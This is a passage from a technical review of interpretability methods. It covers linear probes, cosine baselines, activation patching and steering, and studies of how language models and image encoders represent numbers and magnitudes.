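Co-activation is perfect, because the size latent is at 1, 3 and 5 in both modalities. The cosine between the two modalities' size directions is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The text probe, which takes the first coordinate, ranks the pictures correctly but gives 0.6, 1.8 and 3, or 60 per cent of each true value, so the pictured elephant gets the same reading of 3 as the dog in the caption. The distances between the animals are 2, 2 and 4 in both modalities, and rotating one arrangement by the angle between the directions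 gives the other exactly.

Now suppose images also encode brightness, along (1, 0, 0). The mouse is on snow, with a brightness of 4, the dog is in shade at 1, and the elephant is in the dark at 0. The picture embeddings become (4.6, 0.8, 0), (2.8, 2.4, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The text probe now ranks the mouse as the largest animal, followed by the elephant and then the dog. A probe fitted on many such pictures would do much better, because it could learn the reading vector (0, 1.25, 0), which gives 1, 3 and 5 whatever the brightness.

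This reading vector is at right angles to the text probe, so the weights of the two probes have a cosine of 0, even though the directions that write size into the embeddings have a cosine of 0.6. This makes low cosines between probes hard to interpret. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), probes for orientation on two sets of images had a cosine of at most 0.20, which could mean that the features differed or that the probes had to ignore different things in each set.

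Brightness can also make a probe transfer when text and images share no size direction. If image size lies along (0, 1, 0), the text probe outputs 0 for every animal. But if the larger animals happen to be in the brighter pictures, the probe will rank them correctly because it responds to brightness.

The table compares these cases and adds one in which the image direction is the exact opposite of the text direction.

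| What images encode | Co-activation | Cosine of size directions | Text probe on mouse, dog, elephant | Do the distances match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size along (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6, 1.8, 3.0 | Exactly |
| The same, and brightness along (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 4.6, 2.8, 3.0 | Roughly |
| Size along (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Exactly |
| Size along (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1, −3, −5 | Exactly |

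In the last case, "more" in text corresponds to "less" in images, but the arrangements still match because rotating one by a half turn lines it up with the other. Having the same relations is therefore a weak test for a single quantity. Evenly spaced values of any quantity form a line of evenly spaced points, so five levels of loudness in a music model would match five sizes in an image model perfectly, whether or not the models use a common code for loudness and size. A match is more informative when the items differ in several ways at once, because a single rotation has to fit all the differences.

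Whether the model uses the two size directions in the same way depends on the next layer. If that layer adds the first two coordinates, text size along (1, 0, 0) and image size along (0, 1, 0) have the same effect on the output, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0 and the probe does not transfer. If the layer takes only the third coordinate, the model uses neither direction.

Similar mismatches occur in real models. Lee and colleagues found an image latent and a text latent for baseball in CLIP with a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares tasks rather than modalities. It takes the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 9 from sentences about topics such as quantity, comparison and arithmetic, and measures how much of the variance in one task lies along the main axes of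 another. (In the first case of the example, this overlap would be 0.6², or 36 per cent.) In Qwen2.5-Math, a language model further trained on mathematics, the overlap was usually below 20 per cent, but the canonical correlations were usually between 0.80 and 0.90. The model therefore represents the numbers along largely different directions in each task, but arranges them in much the same way relative to one another.

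### Chance levels

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016.

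A cosine of 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions is almost 13 standard deviations above chance, but it is still a small overlap. A step of length 1 along one direction moves the embedding only 0.2 along the other, and because shared variance is the square of the cosine, the two directions have only 4 per cent of their variance in common. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above the baseline when it exceeds two standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.03, or about 0.1 per cent of shared variance. A threshold this low is suitable for detecting some relation between two directions, but not for showing that they are the same.

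The worked example has the opposite problem. In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so 40 per cent of random pairs would have a cosine above 0.6 or below −0.6.

The formula assumes that vectors are spread evenly in all directions, but the embeddings of real models are not. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average cosines in models of several modalities that would be very unlikely if the vectors were evenly spread. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) considers an extreme case in which the average cosine between any two words is 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 between two uses of the same word would then be no higher than average, so the paper subtracts the average cosine between randomly chosen words.

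Subtracting one embedding from another removes any offset they share, but the difference still tends to lie along the axes where embeddings vary most. If nearly all the variation in a 4,096-dimensional layer were spread over 100 axes, the cosines between random differences would have a standard deviation near 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 would be only two standard deviations from zero. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) deals with this by whitening, which rescales the space so that embeddings vary equally along every axis. It is simpler to build the baseline from the model's own embeddings, as Sonthalia and colleagues do with differences between randomly paired images. For a size direction, we could also compare the text version with image directions for unrelated concepts, such as "indoors".

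The other measures can also find matches by chance. Two SAEs with 4,096 latents each give almost 17 million correlations, some of which will be high by luck, so a match should also hold on image–caption pairs not used to find it. With only nine numbers and at least eight dimensions on each side, canonical correlation will generally find perfect correlations even in random data. To check their Procrustes results, Hu and colleagues shuffled the number labels. The average mismatch was about 0.010 with the correct labels and between 0.077 and 0.273 with shuffled ones.

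### Controls for probes

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for 50 pictures perfectly, even random labels. It should therefore be scored only on pictures left out of the fitting, and refitting it with shuffled labels shows the score expected by chance. Holding out random pictures isn't a very hard test, however, because they resemble the ones used for fitting. A number probe fitted on 1 to 30 dots can also be tested on 31 to 50 dots (a held-out range) or on photographs of apples (a held-out domain). It should keep working in both cases if it has found a number direction, but not if it has only learned what each training number looks like.

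Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure memorization. They were studying probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. The model could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by memorizing them word by word. They define selectivity as

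selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it learned the control task almost as well. Which ELMo layer looked better also depended on the measure. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

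For number, the control would give each numeral a random value, so that "7" might count as 31 in every sentence. A probe could easily memorize the values of only 50 numerals, so selectivity could be low even if the model has a good number direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive. Testing the probe on numerals left out of the fitting would be more decisive.

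*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnaturally simple because they give each word only one label, whereas a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the embeddings. Memorized labels need a long code, so this measure penalizes memorization without a separate control task.

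Another control holds a suspected confound constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls. We can run the same test on the dot pictures by shuffling the numbers among pictures with equal total area. If the probe's score stays the same, the probe was responding to area.

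We can also fit the same probe to a model with random weights, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) did for probes that predict how many rectangles or trapeziums a sample contains. Even a random model passes on much information about its input, such as its length or average brightness. If a probe works equally well on the random model, its success is not evidence of what the trained model learned.

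### Why a readable feature may be unused

A probe that passes all these controls may still have found a direction the model doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and that accuracy doesn't show which of those directions, if any, later layers use.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how far apart the two can be. They fitted linear probes for year of birth to the embeddings of 8,000 names in Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions. To test a probe's direction v, scaled to length 1, they took a base, such as someone born in the 1920s, and a source, such as someone born in the 1980s. They then added this vector to the base's embedding:

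(v·x_source − v·x_base) v

This interchange sets the base's position along v to the source's and changes nothing else. The prompt ended with "was born in 19", so if the model uses v, the next digit it predicts should move from 2 towards 8.

The interchange had almost no effect with an ordinary least-squares probe, but it roughly halved the error between the model's predicted decade and the source's with a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights. Yet the ordinary probe had fitted the birth years much better, with a mean squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe.

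The cause is how the probe distributes its weights. Along each principal axis of the embeddings, the weight is

weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance along the axis + penalty),

and the ordinary probe has a penalty of zero. Suppose an axis that the model uses has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year, which gives a weight of 0.25. A nearly constant axis with a variance of 0.0001 might have a covariance of 0.0001 by sampling error alone, and its weight would be 1, four times as large. With a penalty of 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 axes had no more covariance with the birth year than sampling error could explain, so an ordinary probe has plenty of noise to pick up.

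A held-out test would have revealed the problem with this probe, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names. But when Emneby and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the ordinary probe had almost no effect on the output, even though it was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out data. They chose the size of the ridge penalty by its effect on the output, so the ridge probe's success does not mean that every penalty would work.

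Information can also be present in a place where the model no longer uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes. The network keeps a vector for each square region of the picture and one summary vector from which it computes its answer. The researchers tested these vectors by activation patching, in which they ran the network on two pictures, copied a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

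In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's vector more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the vector did change the answer. For example, the answer changed from 1 to 2 when a square's vector in a picture with one shape was replaced with the same square's vector from a picture with two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary vector has already collected the count by the final layers. A study that probed only the final layers would have found the count in the shapes' vectors, but missed the middle layers, where those vectors affect the answer.

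In multimodal models too, a feature can be easy to probe even when intervening on it has no clear effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL were at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer. Intervening along one direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL the effect was no different from zero.

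### Patching and steering across modalities

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a direction the same way in two modalities is an interchange between them. The experimenter takes a sentence (the base) and gives it a picture's (the source's) position along the supposedly shared direction. In the first case of the worked example, with the elephant's picture as the source and the mouse's caption as the base, an interchange along (1, 0, 0) raises the caption's value from 1 to 3. If the next layer reads size along that direction, the model should then describe the mouse as about the size of a dog. If image size were instead encoded along (0, 1, 0), the same interchange would lower the caption's value to 0, and the model should describe the mouse as smaller.

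*Through the LENS* (2026) applies steering in a similar way. The researchers group a model's internal vectors into clusters, some mainly from text and others mainly from images. They then push the vectors at text positions, image positions or both towards the centre of either kind of cluster, which makes six conditions, and they report that the effects carry over between modalities. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* tests whether text and image vectors that point in similar directions are also used in similar ways, by correlating the cosine between them with how well each steers the other modality.

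Any large enough push will change a model's output, so a steering experiment needs random directions of the same length as controls. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers intervened on the SAE features that contributed most to a probe and compared the effects with those of random controls. They concluded that many of these features were useful for reading the model's state but had little effect on its behaviour. A test of magnitude also needs directions for other concepts as controls. If adding the "animal" direction also makes a model answer "enormous", the effect isn't specific to size. A larger push should also give a larger estimate, and a push in the opposite direction should give a smaller one.

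An intervention that pushes embeddings to unnatural values may also work only through a pathway that is normally inactive. The interchange that Emneby and colleagues used reduces this risk because it copies a value that another name has. It reduces the risk less between modalities, because a value that is normal for a picture may be unlike any that a sentence produces. For example, pictures might range from 0 to 50 along a direction and sentences from 200 to 250. Subtracting each modality's mean before the interchange would keep the new value within the normal range along that direction, but its combination with the rest of the sentence's embedding could still be unnatural.

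## Magnitude directions within text and within images

Comparing a magnitude direction in text with one in images makes sense only if each modality has such a direction. A language model may receive the same number as "580" in a price list and "5.8 × 10²" in a physics paper, and an image encoder may receive three dots, three raised fingers or a handwritten 3. Researchers can nearly always find a direction for a quantity within one narrow set of inputs, but that direction is much less certain to work on other inputs, even for the same quantity in the same modality.

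### Reading a number's value from text

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave seven open language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They fitted a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the model's vector at the numeral's last token (a token is a unit of text the model processes, such as a word or a group of digits). The probe's output should therefore rise by 1 whenever the number doubles, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000.

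In Mistral-7B, a probe fitted on numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation explained more than 99.8 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of new numbers (R² above 0.998). Its median error was about 2.3 per cent of the number's value. On text from scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues warn that the first result was possible only because the probes had overfitted to very specific prompt formats. They also suggest that numbers have many more roles in real papers, and that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces.

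Probes fitted on one notation did not transfer well to the other. The probe fitted on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe fitted on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. A mixed probe can succeed even when transfer is poor. Suppose the model writes the value of ordinary numerals along (1, 0) and the value of numbers in scientific notation along (0, 1). A probe fitted only on ordinary numerals could learn the reading vector (1, 0), which gives 0 for everything in scientific notation. A probe fitted on both would learn (1, 1) and read both perfectly, although the two writing directions are at right angles. The mixed probe therefore shows that one linear formula can read the value in either notation, but not that the model writes the value along one direction.

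The models also made poor use of the information the probes could read. A linear classifier applied at the end of the question picked the larger number at least 93 per cent of the time in all seven models, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the task, with and without an extra training objective that rewarded good classifier readings. The extra objective raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent, although one of the seven models got slightly worse. This suggests that better internal representations help, but the researchers did not test this by changing the representations directly while a model was answering.

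A number's value also differs from its magnitude. For example, −900 is less than 3 but much further from zero. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, tested commercial text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI on numbers with and without minus signs. When the integers were both positive and negative, the axis along which the embeddings varied most separated the signs, and the size of the number appeared only on axes along which they varied less.

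For positive decimals, a linear formula recovered the values with an R² of at least 0.95, but the main axis accounted for only 3 to 29 per cent of the variance in the embeddings. Davies and colleagues regard the rest as noise that obscures the number, which assumes that a numeral's embedding should represent only its value. It can also be useful for an embedding to represent how the numeral is written and what such numerals usually refer to, and a value can be read accurately from a direction that accounts for little of the total variance.

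### Logarithmic spacing and Weber's law

Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can detect is proportional to the magnitude they start from. Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 would need about 120 dots to tell them from 100. A logarithmic scale spaces both pairs equally because their ratios are the same. If language models space numbers in this way, a direction for number would have finer resolution for small numbers.

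AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, sampled numbers near powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020, and projected each model's vectors for them onto the axis along which the vectors varied most. They then estimated β, the factor by which the gaps between successive groups grow. β would be 10 if the model spaced numbers evenly by value, and 1 if it spaced them logarithmically, with equal gaps between groups. Across six models β was between 0.54 and 1.33, much closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. The numbers were poorly ordered in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rank correlation between a number and its position on the axis was only 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other five models.

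The result depended on how AlQuabeh and colleagues chose the axis. When they used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the directions most related to a target, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. The target here was the number itself rather than its logarithm, which probably favoured an axis that spreads out the large numbers. A model's vectors can contain several axes that put numbers in the right order with different spacing, so the axis identified as the model's number direction depends partly on the method.

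Larger numbers also tend to take up more tokens. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random letter strings of matching length. These strings also fell in order along the main axis, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in both Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 respectively for numbers, so length could account for much of the ordering in those two models. It probably does not in Llama-2-7B, where the correlation was 0.97 for numbers and 0.45 for letters.

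*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the distances between all pairs of numbers instead of choosing an axis. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the vectors for each number. This gave 325 distances to compare with two predictions. If the spacing is even, the distance from 100 to 1,000 should be a hundred times the distance from 1 to 10. The two distances should be equal if the spacing is logarithmic.

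Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 16 upper layers of both main models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the best layers of Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The number of digits accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variance in the distances, and the logarithm of the value for 55 to 63 per cent. Cacioli points out that a linear probe can still work well on a logarithmic representation, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

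The logarithmic scale may arise because small numbers are much more common in text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers from web pages and found that the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^−0.77. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should give the finest resolution to the values that occur most often, and a distribution of about this shape favours a logarithmic scale. Testing this explanation would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers, which Cacioli did not do.

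Weber's law is about judgments rather than distances between vectors, and the two models' judgments differed. When Cacioli asked which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama needed a difference of about 20 per cent. This is within the human range of 10 to 25 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 4 to 36 per cent. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. On simple questions such as whether 47 or 83 is larger, Mistral's accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though its vectors had the same logarithmic arrangement as Llama's.

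Cacioli also tested whether Llama uses its number direction by shifting the model's vectors along it during the comparison task. At layer 5 this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, the effect was only about 1.2 times that of random directions. The layer 23 effect is 0.1 points in one part of the paper and 1.1 in another, though the ratio is the same. The direction is questionable, because a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to 26 numbers is perfect at every layer. Later layers might also use magnitude in a way that one linear direction does not capture. Still, the pattern resembles Huang and Chang's finding on counting in images, where the count was easiest to read in layers at which changing it no longer had any effect.

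### Digits as well as values

A numeral such as "911" can be a quantity or a string of digits, as in the emergency telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference between the numbers' logarithms and with the edit distance, which is the fewest single-digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, although 200 is twice 100.

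The logarithmic distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and the edit distance alone explained about 21 per cent. Together they explained about 73 per cent. Each whole number in this range is a single token in these models, so the input does not show that 100 and 200 share digits. The models must have learned from their training text which tokens are written alike.

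Telling the models that the items were integers reduced the influence of spelling, but edit distance alone still accounted for about 16 per cent of the variance. When the prompt called the items strings, the share explained by edit distance rose to 31 per cent and the share explained by logarithmic distance fell to 41 per cent. Unfamiliar notation had a similar effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, logarithmic distance accounted for 78 per cent of the variance for ordinary numerals but only 34 per cent for numerals in base 4, slightly less than edit distance did.

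Marjieh and colleagues report the same mixture inside Llama-3.1-8B, where they fitted one probe for each kind of distance. They also built a practical test in which a model must choose the test tube whose concentration is closest to a target. If the target is 331 and the options are 231 and 357, for example, the right answer is 357, but 231 differs from the target in only one digit, and this similarity led to wrong choices. A steering experiment could easily run into the same problem. If adding a "number" direction turns 331 into 431, the direction could represent a larger quantity or only a different first digit.

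Number representations may contain more than values and digits. Cacioli cites studies in which language models represented each digit of a number on a circle, or represented numbers with a wave-like pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also looks for such waves in the middle layers of several model families. A circle for the last digit puts 9 next to 0, which helps with addition but not with ordering numbers by size. A model could still have a magnitude direction, because a layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a logarithmic scale, several circles and information about spelling.

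### The same numbers in different tasks

The studies described so far mostly used numbers in one kind of sentence at a time, but Hu, Niu and Varma varied the sentences to change the role of the numbers 1 to 9. In "I have a total of 3 apples" the number counts things, and in "A number bigger than two is three" the number three is the outcome of a comparison. Other sentences used the number as a term or a result in addition and multiplication, as the successor or predecessor of another number, or as an example of an odd, even or prime number. Each task had five sentences, with numbers written both as digits and as words. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math.

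The embeddings largely preserved three regularities known from experiments on people in all the tasks except those about odd and prime numbers. Nearby numbers had more similar embeddings than distant ones, similarity depended on the ratio of the two numbers, and for a fixed difference it depended on how large the numbers were. The last effect was stable in BERT but not in Qwen2.5-Math, where it appeared for "greater than" and "the number after" but not for "lower than" and "the number before".

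In Qwen2.5-Math, the tasks mostly used different axes but kept the numbers in a similar arrangement. Successor and predecessor overlapped most, with 36 to 42 per cent of their variance along common axes. In BERT, digits and number words, such as "3" and "three", lay in different regions with a similar internal order, so a language model can have something like a modality gap between two ways of writing the same number.

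Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between the magnitude and parity axes, where parity is whether a number is odd or even. They found the magnitude axis by linear regression and the parity axis by taking the difference between the average embeddings of odd and even numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math the angle was 88.8 degrees, which they interpret as evidence that the model encodes parity independently of magnitude. The angle between magnitude and primality was 68.8 degrees.

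Part of this result may follow from the choice of numbers. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 have an average of 5, and so do the even ones. If the regression predicts each number perfectly from its embedding, it gives 5 for both the average odd embedding and the average even one. The reading vector must then be at right angles to the difference between those two averages, however the model encodes parity. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 have an average of 4.25, while 4, 6, 8 and 9 have an average of 6.75, so for primality the same argument rules out a right angle. Hu and colleagues connect the tilt to composite numbers becoming more frequent as numbers get larger. Steering would be a better test. Moving "three" along the parity axis should change whether the model treats it as odd, but not the size the model assigns to it.

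Other probes also depend on the context in which they are trained. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a language model has left to write in its answer. Probes trained on ordinary questions and answers did better than a simple guess based on the new dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on artificial tasks such as counting did so in only 2 of 28. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on counting was off by an average of 229 tokens on a set of exam questions, while always guessing the median length would have been off by 172.

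Changing the layer seems to affect number probes less than changing the context does. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that probes fitted at one layer work well at the model's other layers, at least for artificial arithmetic prompts.

### From numbers to other quantities in text

A model could place birth years, populations and mountain heights on one scale, since they all appear in text as numbers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B about six properties of people and places: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. They used 1,000 examples of each and predicted the model's answer from its vector for the name of the person or place, using partial least squares. R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43.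 Most of the information lay in two or three dimensions, so each property had a small subspace rather than one direction.

Pushing a name's vector along its property direction changed the model's answer. Without a push, the model gives the philosopher Karl Popper's year of birth as 1902. Increasing pushes along the main birth-year direction moved the answer to 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Pushes the other way gave less orderly answers, first 1887, then 1619, then 1888. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answers ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, which is about the world's population.

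Heinzerling and Inui fitted each property separately, so the good fits do not show whether the population direction is related to elevation. The direct test would be to shift the model's representation of Zittau along the population direction, toward higher values, and then ask the model for the town's elevation. If the model has a common "more" direction, the elevation it gives should rise too. The experimenter would have to choose the properties carefully. High places often have few inhabitants, so a lower answer could simply reflect what the model knows about geography.

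Comparison questions might also reveal a common direction. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) found that interventions on subspaces for birth year, death year and latitude changed a language model's answers about which of two people was born first or which place lay further north. It fitted a separate model for the yes-or-no answer. As with the brain recordings discussed earlier, a direction that worked for all three questions might represent only the answer.

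Cacioli's study included plain numbers, durations from one second to a year, and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. All three had a similarly compressed arrangement, but this is weak evidence for a common code, because any two quantities with logarithmic spacing would match. Even durations did not have a common code across units. Expressions for the same duration in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than expressions for different durations in the same unit. The models did no better than chance at comparing durations or distances. Converting the units may have been the obstacle, but Cacioli did not run the planned version with a single unit.

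Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, examined this obstacle in more detail. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a model could convert both to one scale. In logarithms to base 10, the correct margin is

log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ −0.04,

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the units in metres. The first two terms give the difference between the numerals, about +1.96, and the other two give the difference between the units, −2. The negative sum means that 1.2 m is longer. Alternatively, the model could take a rough vote, in which the larger numeral favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m.

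The seven models that Sasaki and colleagues tested made most of their mistakes near a margin of zero. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict the strength of a model's preference from different cues. For Qwen3-4B, on pairs of metric lengths that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the correct margin explained only 2 per cent of the variance in the model's preference, and the two lengths on a common scale explained about 4 per cent. Which numeral and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent.

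They then intervened, giving the model's vectors the numeral difference from one question and the unit difference from another. At every layer they report, the model's answer followed the sum of the two differences more often than it followed interventions on the two converted lengths. Interventions on the converted lengths still did better than chance, so some information about total length is present. The method also learned a 512-dimensional subspace for each difference, far larger than a single direction. Even for length alone, these models seem to rely more on separate directions or subspaces for numerals and units than on a single scale of length.

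### Two and three in images

The same quantity can look very different from one picture to the next. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh asked whether image encoders represent the change from two to three as the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and computer-generated spheres. They studied 46 encoders and ten concepts: number, age, kind of object and seven attributes such as clean or dirty and bright or dark. The pictures for age showed faces and hands, and those for cleanliness included carpets, kitchens and pools.

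No two photographs differ only in the number of fingers. The researchers therefore paired each picture of two with a picture of three of the same kind, choosing the pairs that made the total distance between embeddings as small as possible. This should match the pictures in style and other respects, provided that similar pictures have similar embeddings. For each pair k they calculated the difference

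Δₖ = embedding of the "three" picture − embedding of the "two" picture.

The average of these differences within one kind of picture, S, is the direction v_S. Direction consistency measures how well v_S matches the individual differences in another kind, S′:

DC(S, S′) = average of cos(Δₖ, v_S) over the pairs in S′.

When S and S′ are the same, the average excludes the tested pair so that the pair cannot help define the direction. A score counts as significant if it is reliably higher than the score for randomly paired pictures. A concept's fragmentation is the share of combinations of two different kinds whose score is not significant. It is 0 if every direction carries over at least partly to every other kind, and 1 if no direction carries over to any other kind.

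Within one kind of picture, 99.1 per cent of 2,530 tests were significant. Across kinds, 52.2 per cent of 13,984 tests were significant, and this share varied greatly by concept.

| Change | Significant within one kind (%) | Significant across kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0 | 81.7 |
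| Bright to dark | 99.5 | 77.2 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0 | 68.5 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a direction carries over when the visual evidence stays the same. Old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, and a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch. Three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such feature. Brightness fits this explanation fairly well, since less light makes most scenes darker in a similar way. Some of the low figures may also reflect small samples, because the attributes had only 30 pictures per group, compared with 100 for number.

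Results varied as much between encoders as between concepts. In a vision transformer trained to label images, 8 of the 12 combinations for two and three were no better than random, for a fragmentation score of 0.67. In CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, all 12 were significant, for a score of 0. For cleanliness, fragmentation was 0.92 in the vision transformer and 0.08 in CLIP.

A fragmentation of 0 does not mean that CLIP has one direction for the step from two to three. Its scores across kinds ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, far below the 0.51 to 0.74 within kinds. Individual differences are noisy, which lowers both sets of scores. If the noise in one kind of picture is unrelated to the direction from another, then

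DC(S, S′) ≈ DC(S′, S′) × cos(v_S, v_S′),

and dividing the score across kinds by the score within S′ gives an estimate of the cosine between the two directions. For dots and spheres in CLIP, this gives 0.29 / 0.72 ≈ 0.40 in one direction and 0.21 / 0.51 ≈ 0.41 in the other. The table applies the calculation to CLIP and to SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, and averages the two estimates for each combination. They never differ by more than about 0.02.

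| Kinds of picture | CLIP: estimated cosine | SigLIP: estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Dots and spheres | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Fingers and digits | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Fingers and spheres | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dots and digits | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Digits and spheres | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Dots and fingers | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Cosines of 0.41 and 0.15 correspond to angles of about 66 and 81 degrees, so these directions are related but far from identical. The closest match in both encoders is between dots and spheres, where adding a third object usually also covers more of the picture. MAE, an encoder trained without captions to fill in missing parts of images, had a significant match only between dots and spheres. We would expect this if the direction represented covered area, but it could also represent the number of separate objects.

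Sonthalia and colleagues found that encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also had more consistent directions across kinds. For two and three, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.68, and they describe the trend as a gradual convergence towards abstract directions. Part of this correlation probably comes from the measure because, by the approximation above, less noise raises the score across kinds even if the angle between the directions stays the same. But noise cannot explain the whole difference between encoders. The supervised transformer's scores within kinds were 0.45 to 0.59, not much lower than CLIP's, but none of its scores across kinds was above 0.05.

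The researchers also used the direction from one kind of picture to sort pictures of another kind into twos and threes. This worked better in encoders that were more consistent across kinds of picture, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

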